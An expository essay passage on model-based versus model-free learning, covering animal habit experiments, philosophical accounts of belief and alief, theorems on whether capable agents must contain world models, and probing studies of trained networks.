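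An agent can also use a model to improve its cached values. In Dyna, a method that Daw, Gershman and colleagues mention, the agent learns from experiences it simulates with its model. A rat that learned that the food was worthless could imagine pressing the lever five times before it next saw the lever. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's cached value would have fallen to 5.9, and the rat would go straight to the chain. The rat would only be comparing two stored numbers when it chose, though an observer would take this for planning. Switching at once therefore shows that the agent used a model at some point, though it may not have planned when it chose.

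Planning can in turn depend on stored values. A chess player can look three moves ahead and then judge the resulting positions from experience. An agent that plans this way may do well on a devaluation test if the food is within three steps, and fail if it is further away.

Daw and colleagues expected to find a separate model-free system in the brain. Instead, activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers associate with model-free prediction errors, seemed to reflect both planned and stored values, in proportions that matched each person's choices. They suggested that planned values might help train stored ones, as in Dyna. Later researchers have disputed these results because, after correcting flaws they found in the earlier analyses, they saw no model-free prediction errors in the region.

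Even habits may not fit neatly into this division. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig question the common practice of modelling habits as choices by stored value. The players in the 2011 experiment tended to repeat their first choice whether or not they had won, which past reward alone doesn't explain. Someone who takes the same seat at every meeting may be repeating what they did last time, without any stored estimate of how good the seat is.

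### What model-free learning takes for granted

Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that even a "model-free" agent, despite the name, must assume something about its surroundings to learn to act well. Credit assignment means using feedback to improve a strategy, which is hard because the agent must work out which actions led to which rewards. It might take the decisive action at step 12 and not receive the reward until step 32.

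A model helps an agent connect rewards to actions. A company whose profits fall can check whether its costs rose or its sales dropped, and may be able to trace lower sales to a fault in one product. It can also recognise when a recession is to blame rather than its strategy. Without a model, an agent needs another way to make the connection, and Demski argues that the usual methods all rely on assumptions.

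Programmers often let an agent play a simulated game thousands of times and keep whichever policy scores best. The agent doesn't need to predict the consequences of its actions, but only because the programmers have already supplied a good model of the game. Demski considers this cheating. Many methods also divide experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and assume that each reward was earned by actions in the same episode, but an animal's life isn't divided this way.

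Q-learning assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its present state. If a lever gave food worth 10 only when a light was on in the next room, and the light was on half the time, a rat that couldn't see the light would learn a value of about 5, even though each press would yield either 10 or nothing.

Policy gradient methods adjust the agent's tendencies directly and credit each reward to all the actions that came before it. Demski compares this to a company that earns $100,000 in a quarter and gives its chief executive a share without knowing whether she deserves it. Some of these payments will reward bad decisions, but the errors should cancel out over many quarters. As far as Demski can tell, this works only if the agent keeps returning to similar situations, which could take far too long in real life.

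He also describes a learner proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which undoes its recent changes whenever its average reward since making them is worse than its lifetime average. This method doesn't require episodes or repeated situations. But if all rewards shrink steadily, each new period looks worse than the past, and the learner keeps discarding what it has learned.

In actor-critic learning, the actor holds the policy and the critic learns to predict total future reward. If the critic's prediction rises from 5 to 8 after a move, the actor becomes more likely to make that move again, even if the reward is still a long way off. People classify this method as model-free because nothing in it predicts what the agent will see next. Demski replies that the critic is still a predictor, even though it predicts only a single number.

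In a part of the essay he presents as speculative, Demski suggests that learning to act always depends on learning to predict. Someone who predicts rain can learn the right answer by seeing the weather, but taking one job doesn't show them what another would have been like. Policy gradient methods seem to be at least a partial exception, since they can learn from rewards without a critic.

His main point is sound, but he uses "model" more broadly than is usual in reinforcement learning. Assuming that rewards belong to the current game helps an agent learn which moves are good, but not what any move leads to. A critic is only a black-box model of expected reward. Neither would help the rat at the lever, because learning that food is worthless is useful only to an agent that has recorded that the lever gives food.

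## When beliefs drive actions

A rat that knows the lever gives food may still press it by habit, and people also act by habit even when they know much more. Suppose a commuter reaches the same junction every evening. He can get home in 12 minutes by turning left over the bridge, or in 20 by turning right onto the ring road. One day he hears on the radio that the bridge is closed. He believes it, and he could draw a map of the town from memory, but he is talking to a friend and turns left as usual.

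A belief drives an action if changing the belief alone, with no new reward for the action, would change the action in the way the agent's goals require. The commuter's belief about the bridge doesn't drive his turn, because he goes left with or without it. The condition about goals rules out cases like that of another driver, who is so annoyed by the news that she misses her usual lane and goes right. Her belief caused the turn, but the turn suited her goals only by luck. If telling her on another day that the ring road is closed also annoys her into turning right, her beliefs aren't guiding her route.

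### Maps by which we steer

The philosopher Frank Ramsey said that beliefs are maps by which we steer. The map people steer by normally depends on what they are doing. In *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) gives the example of the Melways, a street directory that most drivers in Melbourne kept in their cars when he was growing up there. Party invitations gave its page and grid numbers, and guests used them to find their own way. But it was unsuited to hiking because it was heavy, left out many trails and showed almost nothing of the hills.

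For Weatherson, believing something means being willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation. He describes two baseball fans choosing between two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year, and Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that B can't do worse than A. Mack wonders whether it was 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely, and concludes that B is probably better. Both choose B, although only Sully treats the date as settled. If B paid just a dollar more than A, Mack might switch to A, but Sully wouldn't.

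Weatherson requires only that a person would take the belief as given in some possible decision. The commuter meets this requirement, since he would plan around the closure if he sat down to plan. So he believes the bridge is closed, even though he isn't acting on that belief at the junction.

### A belief and a desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this idea into a test for animals in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They argued that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires unless experiments show that it meets two criteria:

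- Belief: the action depends on a belief that it will bring about some outcome.
- Desire: the action depends on wanting that outcome.

The belief and the desire have to work together, as in "I want food, pressing the lever gives food, so I'll press the lever". According to *Actions and Habits* (2018), researchers test for desire by changing how much the outcome is worth to the animal. To test for belief, they have to show that this change affects the action because of the link between the action and the outcome. A habit doesn't meet both criteria, though it may respond to many things.

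An experiment by Wayne Hershberger shows why the belief criterion is needed. He put chicks in a runway where the food bowl moved away faster than they approached it, and moved towards them if they walked away. The chicks kept running after it. They wanted the food, but they weren't acting on a correct belief about how to get it. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might have had a mistaken belief. If running at the bowl still works 30% of the time, a chick could reasonably keep believing that this is how to get food.

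In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) answered with the record of a single pigeon. The pigeon had begun to peck at a small visual signal that had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food on any trial when the pigeon pecked. Because the signal no longer predicted food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice across 40 trials.

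Food that came without a peck revived the pigeon's pecking. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, this food should have weakened the belief. A simpler explanation is that pigeons peck at whatever signals food.

Heyes and Dickinson also wanted a strict test because people readily explain things by beliefs and desires, and could do so even for a sunflower turning to the sun. Evolution makes this habit harder to correct, because it gives animals behaviour that looks sensible in their usual surroundings whether or not they reason about it. So an experimenter has to create a situation where the usual behaviour no longer works.

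Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found that making rats thirsty instead of hungry changed how hard they worked for sugar water only if they had already had the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that step would wrongly conclude that the rats had no beliefs about what their actions earned, when they just hadn't learned what sugar water is worth to a thirsty rat. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such mistakes are likely, but they think explanations by belief can be credible only if we reject some of them.

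### A maze without food

The experiments began with a dispute about what animals learn from reward. Edward Thorndike thought a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, such as seeing a lever and pressing it, and that the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. Edward Tolman thought animals learn what leads to what. As Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe his view, goal-directed behaviour relies on an internal model of the environment, not only on a history of actions and feedback.

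Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 with a maze that had 14 choice points, each with one dead end. Hungry rats ran it once a day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found any and improved only a little. A third group first found food on the 11th day. On the 12th day, these rats made about as few errors as those that had found food from the start. They had apparently been learning the maze during the days without food.

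This is hard to explain with the simplest kind of stored values. When a learner that relies on them first finds food on day 11, only the value of its last turn goes up. On day 12 the increase can reach the turn before that, and it won't reach the first of the 14 turns until day 24, a week after the experiment ended. A learner that updates every turn of a run together would be quicker, but it would also credit the wrong turns it took on day 11.

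The result still does not show that rats plan. An agent with a successor representation, which stores how often each action leads to each later place, would also improve as soon as one of those places had food in it. Reaching the end may well have been rewarding even for the unfed rats, because the experimenters then took them out of the maze.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested the belief more directly by using two kinds of food pellet. Each rat earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other kind free. They then made one kind unpleasant by letting the rat eat it and injecting lithium chloride, which made the rat ill. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for the others it was the free kind. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer gave any pellets.

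The rats whose earned pellets had made them ill pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, and pressing gave neither group anything in the test, so neither illness alone nor learning during the test can explain the difference. The groups differed only in whether the pellet that made them ill was the one they got by pressing, so the rats must have remembered which pellet pressing produced. Shea (2008) calls immediate, strong sensitivity to this kind of change the signature of goal-directed choice.

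With more training, an animal's actions can stop depending on the value of their outcome. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food had made them ill, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing.

A single rat can also make both kinds of choice within a few seconds. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were full and neither action produced anything, they pressed the lever about as readily as before but were much less likely to go on to pull the chain. The agent that Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated showed a similar split between the lever and the food tray.

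Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross (2003) found evidence that long training doesn't erase a rat's belief about what a lever gives. They trained rats to press a lever for food until spoiling the food no longer reduced their pressing, then temporarily switched off a small region at the front of the brain, the infralimbic cortex, just before the test. These rats now pressed less for the spoiled food. Switching off part of the brain can't have taught them what the lever gives, so they must have known it already without acting on it.

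### Breaking the link

Experimenters can also leave the food as it is and change what the action does. Balleine describes the usual method, called contingency degradation, which makes the outcome more likely without the action. A simple measure of the link is

strength of link = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in each second when it presses, and no chance in a second when it doesn't. The link is then 0.05. If the experimenter starts giving free pellets in 5% of the seconds without a press, the link falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Food still follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer gets the rat any extra food, so rats that know this should stop.

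A learner with stored values would eventually stop too. Its value for pressing would stay the same, but its value for doing nothing would rise to match. A better design has two actions with different outcomes, such as a lever for pellets and a chain for sugar water. If only pellets arrive free, doing nothing becomes more attractive compared with either action. A rat that stops pressing the lever but goes on pulling the chain must have connected each action with its own outcome. (The experimenter also has to check that the rat hasn't just had enough pellets.)

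### Trying to give people habits

People seem to form habits in the same way. Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has moved house but drives to the old address while talking to a friend. Such habits have been difficult to produce in a laboratory, but Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported doing so in 2009. Their participants pressed buttons for snacks on one day or over three days, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

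Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times, without success, to show that longer training makes people's actions less flexible. They used two versions of a task in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, one task with rewards, and two attempts to repeat the snack experiment.

This doesn't mean people have no habits. Three days is short compared with years of driving home, and people in an experiment tend to pay attention. Many tasks for people also involve several actions and outcomes, which slows habit formation in rats. Or the habit may form, but people have time to overrule it. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then changed some of the keys. With enough time to think, people pressed the new keys. When they had to respond within about half a second, those with several days of practice often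 pressed the old ones.

So the human experiments don't yet show that repetition alone stops people's beliefs from driving their actions. Time and attention also seem to matter. The commuter example is consistent with this, since he would probably have gone right if he had been alone in the car.

### Does planning need gears?

It is tempting to think that people who understand how something works choose by a model, and that people who don't have to choose by stored values. One could argue for this as follows:

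1. To plan, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took actions it hasn't yet tried.
2. A gears-level model can provide this, because it shows how the parts of the system would respond.
3. Stored values can't, because they only summarise how past actions turned out.
4. So gears-level understanding is what separates model-based from model-free choice.

The third premise needs a small correction. A driver who has learned that wide roads are usually quick has some estimate for a wide road he has never taken. But news that a bridge on that road is closed can't change his estimate.

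The larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise shows that gears are one way to get the answers, but not that they are the only way. Suppose a program predicts how long any route in town will take at any hour, using numbers that its designers fitted to millions of past journeys and no model of roads or junctions. A visitor can use it to compare two routes she has never driven and choose the faster one. She is planning, because she chooses by consequences, but neither she nor the program has a gears-level understanding of the traffic.

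The program is reliable only within the range of its data. If the old bridge closes for the first time, the program will still predict 12 minutes for a left turn. Someone who knows how the roads connect can cross the bridge off the map and work out the new time. If the bridge is five minutes from the junction, a driver who goes left will spend five minutes getting there, five coming back and 20 on the ring road, for a total of 30 minutes. Gears-level understanding helps most with planning when something changes that nobody has seen change before.

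On an ordinary evening the program may well be the better guide. A person who knows every road but not how traffic builds up on Fridays could easily choose worse than the visitor. The bakery example involved the same tradeoff, since the model that left out a real cause predicted better when there were few records.

The argument is also incomplete, because having a model doesn't mean using it. The overtrained rats had learned what the lever gave but didn't act on that knowledge. The people whose mouse movements showed that they knew a task's structure didn't act on it either. The commuter has a gears-level understanding by any of the definitions so far, since he knows the roads and could work out the 30 minutes, but he doesn't use it at the junction.

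### Four drivers at the junction

The two distinctions therefore give four combinations. Suppose four drivers all hear that the old bridge is closed.

| | Works out which way to go | Turns by habit |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows how the roads connect** | Crosses the bridge off the map, compares 30 minutes with 20, and turns right | Turns left, but could have named the ring road if asked |
| **Doesn't know how the roads connect** | Asks the program about both routes and takes the shorter | Turns left and has no other way home to suggest |

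The driver in the bottom right might be someone who followed spoken directions for a year until she no longer needed them. She and the commuter behave the same way at the junction and would differ only at the barrier, where the commuter would turn round and go home by the ring road, while she would have to ask somebody the way.

The visitor with the program may also turn left, if the program's data doesn't include the closure. An observer at the junction would then see three drivers make the same mistake. But if a passenger tells the visitor that the left turn now takes 30 minutes, she will turn right, because she is comparing times and one of them has changed. A new belief is enough to change her choice, whereas the commuter turned left despite already having a better belief than hers.

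Gears-level understanding and planning tend to go together. Planning often gives a person a reason to learn how things work, and understanding a system lets them plan for more situations. People also use gears-level understanding to set up habits. The commuter may have studied a map in his first week, worked out that the bridge was quickest, and never thought about it again. His habit came from a gears-level model, but the habit doesn't change when he updates the model.

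Demski's 2017 essay *Gears Level & Policy Level* also treats these as separate matters. Demski contrasts gears-level thinking with analogies, loose verbal arguments and rules of thumb. Policy-level thinking, which he contrasts with habit, stimulus and response, and reinforcement learning, means examining one's usual way of thinking or acting and choosing a rule for a whole class of situations instead of a single action. He says the gears level and the policy level aren't opposites, and he recommends that planners have a gears-level model of their own errors, which belongs to both levels.

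Demski describes three steps that would suit the commuter. He would notice what he is doing, work out what usually triggers it and what follows, and then adjust his policy. He might find that he only goes wrong when he has company, and decide to set the satellite navigation before driving off with a passenger. This wouldn't add to his knowledge of the roads, but it would help him use it. The title of a short post Demski published in 2018, *The map has gears. They don't always turn*, fits the commuter's problem.

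Demski's second contrast isn't quite the one between model-based and model-free choice, though. Reinforcement learning includes methods that plan, and someone can plan a single journey carefully without thinking about their policy. Demski also says that habit has its place. On evenings when the bridge is open, habit gets the commuter home in 12 minutes and leaves him free to talk.

### Is the habit itself a belief?

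All this assumes that the commuter believes the bridge is closed and that his habit is not a belief. Some philosophers hold dispositional accounts, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak, feel and reason as if it were true. Someone who thought the bridge was open would turn left, so on these accounts the commuter's turning left seems to count towards his believing that it is open.

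Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends an account of this kind, thinks that people with a mixture of dispositions are often in between believing and not believing, and that there may be no further fact to discover. He also allows for excuses, and being distracted for one evening is a good one. It is more plausible that the commuter is in between if he drives to the barrier every evening for a month while telling everybody that the bridge is closed.

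The commuter may instead have both beliefs and keep them apart. The philosopher David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments and that different fragments guided him in different situations. The commuter might likewise rely on one belief in conversation and the other when driving.

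This is a fair description of Lewis, because he could have used either fragment to answer questions or plan a walk. But as far as we know, the commuter's driving "map" only ever makes him turn left. He wouldn't recommend the bridge to a visitor or bet that it is open. By Weatherson's standard, the map isn't a belief unless there is some decision in which the commuter would take an open bridge as given. A stored value doesn't need to represent the bridge either, because it could be just a number attached to the left turn.

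Tamar Szabó Gendler proposed a separate name for such states in *Alief and Belief* (2008). She had left her wallet at home on a trip and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it to put the money in. Gendler says that she believed the wallet was at home but also had an "alief", an automatic, associative state that joins a way of seeing the situation to a feeling and a readiness to act. Another of her examples is a visitor who trembles on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon while believing that it is perfectly safe.

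Aliefs don't respond to evidence as beliefs do, which is the feature we need to explain the commuter. But Greg Currie and Anna Ichino think the word covers too much, because Gendler's examples involve several different kinds of state that psychologists can already describe without it. Eric Mandelbaum asks whether an alief has the sort of content that can be true or false. If it does, it looks like a belief, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how it could explain such specific behaviour.

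The experiments partly support the complaint that the word covers too much. A habit of pressing a lever persists after the food becomes disgusting, so it needn't involve any feeling about the food, whereas the reaction on the glass walkway is mostly fear. The two also need different remedies. The nervous visitor may need to stand on the glass until the fear fades, while a "bridge closed" sign at the junction would probably be enough for the commuter, because at the moment he has to turn, it would remind him of what he already believes.

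## Whether a capable agent must have a world model

The commuter who drives to the closed bridge clearly has a model of the town, since he could draw a map of it. An animal or a computer program often can't draw or describe what it knows, so an observer may be able to judge it only by how well it performs. Some researchers have tried to prove that the right kind of success shows that an agent has a world model, an internal representation of how its environment changes, including in response to its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that people use the term for many different things, including programs that generate video. The proofs are about something narrower, the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

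### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby, whose pendulum appeared earlier, published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to control an outcome, such as a thermostat. They counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy, which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain.

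Suppose half of all days are hot and half are cold. A room reaches 20 degrees without heating on hot days. On cold days it reaches 20 with the heating on and 10 with it off. If a regulator flips a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat the room, the temperature is 20 degrees on 75% of days and 10 on the rest, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always heats the room on cold days, the entropy falls to 0. In general, choosing at random between two actions never makes the outcome more predictable than always choosing the better one. So at least one of the best regulators always does the same thing in the same state.

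That is all the theorem proves, as *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because it matches each state of the system with an action, here "cold" with "on" and "hot" with "off". But the match can be trivial. If the room is a cellar that stays at 12 degrees in any weather, a regulator that does nothing is perfect, and it matches every kind of day with the same action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and refers readers to Wentworth's 2021 essay *Fixing the good regulator theorem*.

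Wentworth also objected that the theorem scores outcomes by how predictable they are, not by whether they are good, so a room that is always at −10 degrees scores as well as one that is always at 20. He also objected that the regulator in the theorem sees the whole state of the system, so it doesn't need to remember or work out anything.

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a payoff to maximise and only partial evidence about the system. The regulator also has to store what it has learned before it finds out which task it will face. Suppose you look at the sky in the morning, write yourself a note and forget everything else. At noon you learn how much trouble an umbrella would be today, and therefore how likely rain has to be before you should carry one. If that threshold is always 50%, the note only has to record whether to take the umbrella. But if the threshold could be anything, your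 notes have to distinguish every chance of rain. A 60% chance and a 70% chance need different notes, for example, because at a threshold of 65% you should carry the umbrella only in the second case. He concluded that with a wide enough range of tasks, a good regulator has to store the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the states of the system.

### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, asked what an agent must know to go on making good decisions after its environment has changed. They assumed that:

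- The agent makes a single decision, which affects its payoff but not the rest of the environment.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- An experimenter can intervene on any of the environment's variables, or choose at random between interventions, and the agent knows what the experimenter has done and with what probabilities.
- The agent then makes the best decision without any further practice.

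Under these assumptions, someone who knows the payoffs can use the agent's decisions to work out a complete causal model of the variables that affect the payoff, including which variables influence which and how strongly. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but not its average.

The panel with two lights illustrates the proof. Lights X and Y agree 90% of the time, and a record of the lights can't show whether X causes Y. Suppose an agent bets on Y without seeing either light. A correct bet on "on" pays $3 and a correct bet on "off" pays $1. The experimenter turns X on, and also forces Y off with probability 1 − *q*. If *c* is the chance that Y is on when X has been turned on and nobody touches Y, then the chance that Y is on is *qc*. Betting on "on" is better when

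3*qc* > 1 − *qc*, or *qc* > ¼

The observer raises *q* from 0 until the agent changes its bet. If X causes Y, then *c* is 0.9 and the agent should switch when *q* reaches 0.28. If X doesn't cause Y, then *c* is 0.5 and the agent should switch at 0.5. The observer can therefore tell from the switching point whether X causes Y. The full proof repeats this for every other variable, working backwards from the ones that affect the payoff directly.

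Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also considered an agent whose expected payoff is slightly below the best possible. The recovered probabilities are then slightly wrong, with an error proportional to the shortfall, and the observer may miss some weak causal links.

The theorem also implies that no amount of training on the record of the lights alone can guarantee good bets after every intervention.

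The last assumption is strong, though. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment and can't be experimented on. A good doctor can handle many such changes, but nobody can handle every possible one. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't establish how much.

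### Reading the odds of a door from a robot's lamps

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed in their 2025 paper and varied the agent's goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees which state it is in and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For each goal of depth *n* or less, an agent with a failure rate of δ (delta) has at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success.

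They proved that an observer can estimate any transition probability *p* from such an agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The possible error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can achieve deeper goals.

To see how the method works, suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door, which then closes again. The robot also has a blue lamp and a red lamp. An observer who doesn't know how often the button works gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can light the blue lamp and then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most *k* times. Or it can light the red lamp and press ten times, with the door opening more than *k* times. The robot can't influence the door's luck, so all it can do is pick the likelier result. If the button really works 70% of the time, the chances are:

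| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

The observer raises *k* until the robot switches from the red lamp to the blue one, which happens at 7. Richens and colleagues subtract a half and divide by the number of presses, so the estimate is 6.5/10, or 65%. With 100 presses, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 69.5%. The observer only has to see which lamp the robot lights first and can make the estimate without watching the door.

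A less reliable robot gives a rougher estimate. If its failure rate is 50%, it may choose the worse lamp whenever that lamp's chance is at least half of the other's. Its choice could therefore change at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 55% to 75%.

The observer could also use simpler goals, asking the robot to choose between ten openings in a row (a 2.8% chance) and a run of failures. A competent robot will choose the ten openings over three failures in a row (2.7%), but will choose two failures in a row (9%) over the ten openings. These two choices show that the button works between about 70% and 75% of the time.

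Richens and colleagues tested a method like this in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. The recovered probabilities were wrong by 0.17 on average for the least trained agents and goals up to ten steps deep, and by 0.03 for the most trained agents and goals up to 200 steps deep. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. But these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one. The claim about agents trained without a model depends on the proof.

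*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two assumptions from the earlier result, extending it to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below 50%. If the robot flips a coin to choose its lamp, it has a 50% chance of success whatever *k* is. The best possible chance is at most 100%, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is at most 50%, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. A robot with a failure rate of 20% can't choose by coin flip, because when *k* is 8 it has to light the blue lamp at least 76% of the time. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals, because goals that offer only two sequences are enough.

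### Agents that escape

An agent that only needs to get the next step right doesn't have to know any transition probabilities. Suppose a second robot has two buttons, and each of its goals is either to have the door open or to have it closed immediately after one press. If both buttons open the door with the same probability, pressing the first one is always a best choice, whatever that probability is. An observer therefore can't learn the probability from the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals.

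An agent with only one long-term goal can also do without a world model. If the first robot only has to get through the door eventually, it can press the button until the door opens, whether the button works nine times in ten or once in ten. Similarly, a rat that presses a lever because of a stored value can do very well without recording what the lever gives. The theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many goals, including goals they haven't practised.

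Even these agents can be ignorant of rare events. If the button worked only 1% of the time, ten presses would have a 90% chance of producing no openings, so a perfect robot would light the blue lamp for every *k*. The observer would conclude that the button never works, and the robot could believe this too and still succeed at all these goals.

### A model of the door, not of the robot

The new theorems recover a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour alone. This is consistent with Wentworth's gearbox example, where no amount of data about a crank and a wheel is enough to tell whether there are three gears or five between them, because the recovered model doesn't describe the agent's internals. We can learn from the lamps how often the button opens the door, but we can't learn what is inside the robot.

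Suppose one robot stores the probability 0.7 and uses it to calculate the chances whenever it gets a goal. Another calculates nothing and looks up each goal in a long table that lists which lamp to light. If the two robots always light the same lamps, an observer will recover the same probability from both and can't tell which one has the table. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, both robots contain a world model because the probability follows from their choices. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows about its environment in any deeper sense.

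This weakens the paper's claim that there is no model-free path to a general agent. Many researchers call an agent model-free because of how it learns or chooses, and the theorem doesn't rule out training a general agent in a model-free way. It implies that the resulting agent would also have the information in a world model. That is still an important result, because it means a general agent's abilities are limited by what can be learned about its environment.

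The recovered model is also a black-box model of the door. It gives the chance that pressing the button opens the door, but not whether failures come from a loose wire or a stiff hinge. If someone oils the hinge, the old figure of 70% may be wrong, and the theorem doesn't imply that the robot would know the new one. An agent needs the causal knowledge described in the 2024 theorem to cope with changes like that. Richens and colleagues note that handling new environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. For example, an agent that only watches the two lights and never has to predict the effect of a battery doesn't need to know whether X causes Y.

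### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out how it stores and uses information. They often use a probe, a small separate program trained to read some feature of the world from the network's internal activity.

The best-known example involves Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from earlier moves, without showing it a board. A probe could still read the discs' positions from the network's activity. When the researchers changed this internal board, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position, even if the position was unlike any in its training. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's success alone, since a network can carry information it doesn't use. However, Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in a draft, *Interpretability (Propositional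 and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, that the results depend on what researchers look for. Probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours".

*Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning in a network trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Using probes, the researchers could read from the network's activity which moves and pushes it was going to make on particular squares. When they altered these internal plans, its behaviour changed to match. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra time to think. So an agent can learn to plan even if nobody gives it a model or a planning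 procedure.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did very well. But when they adapted it to new physics tasks, such as finding the force on a planet, it failed to apply Newton's mechanics. It seemed to have learned task-specific rules of thumb rather than a general model of the physics.

A network can predict orbits without knowing about forces, just as anyone who has seen a planet go round a few times can predict where it will be next year by assuming it will keep to the same path. But suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass. A person using that rule would predict another lap, while Newton's laws imply that a planet on a circular orbit would have just enough speed to escape the sun's gravity.

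This doesn't conflict with the theorems, because the network was good at one kind of prediction but not at handling a wide range of goals or changes. The studies show that we can't tell from how an agent was trained whether it will have a model. The Sokoban player learned to plan though it was trained only on rewards, while the orbit network was trained only to predict and still didn't learn the mechanics that produce the orbits.

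### Where to look for beliefs

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can show what a network believes. Researchers usually list the features that beliefs should have, then look for something inside the network that has them. One list requires beliefs to be mostly true, fit together, cover many subjects and guide behaviour.

A probe can easily detect something other than what it was meant to find. One early probe for truth was trained only on affirmative sentences, and it failed when other researchers tried it on sentences containing "not". Even a probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be detecting what experts widely believe, if truth and expert belief nearly always coincide in its examples.

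Friedman and Duede worry mainly that a network might accept a claim without believing it. An engineer may design a bridge for a load of 40 tonnes although she expects it never to carry more than 20. She uses the figure of 40 in all her calculations, and it fits with everything else in the design. But she wouldn't bet on a 40-tonne lorry crossing the bridge, and she would use a lower figure if the extra steel became too expensive. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. To find out whether a network believes a claim or only accepts it, we have to see what it does in many situations, and a probe trained on one set of sentences won't show this.

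Friedman and Duede compare this with research on weakly electric fish. Researchers had applied electrical signals to the whole fish, and these signals turned out to resemble those from other fish. They tried narrower signals, like those prey produce, only after watching fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede recommend studying networks in the same order, starting with how they behave under varied instructions, conversations and tools. They would still use internal evidence, but they don't think it should be the largest part of the work.

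Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give more importance to what happens inside the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, and that researchers can extract them. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches each intermediate step.

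For example, one program could add the numbers from 1 to 10 in order, passing through 1, 3, 6 and 10 on its way to 55. Another could multiply 10 by 11 and halve the result. Only the intermediate steps distinguish them, so an explanation that fits the first program would predict the second's answer correctly but be wrong about how it got there. Researchers who study networks have an advantage over biologists because they can measure every step exactly, change any of them and repeat the experiment perfectly.

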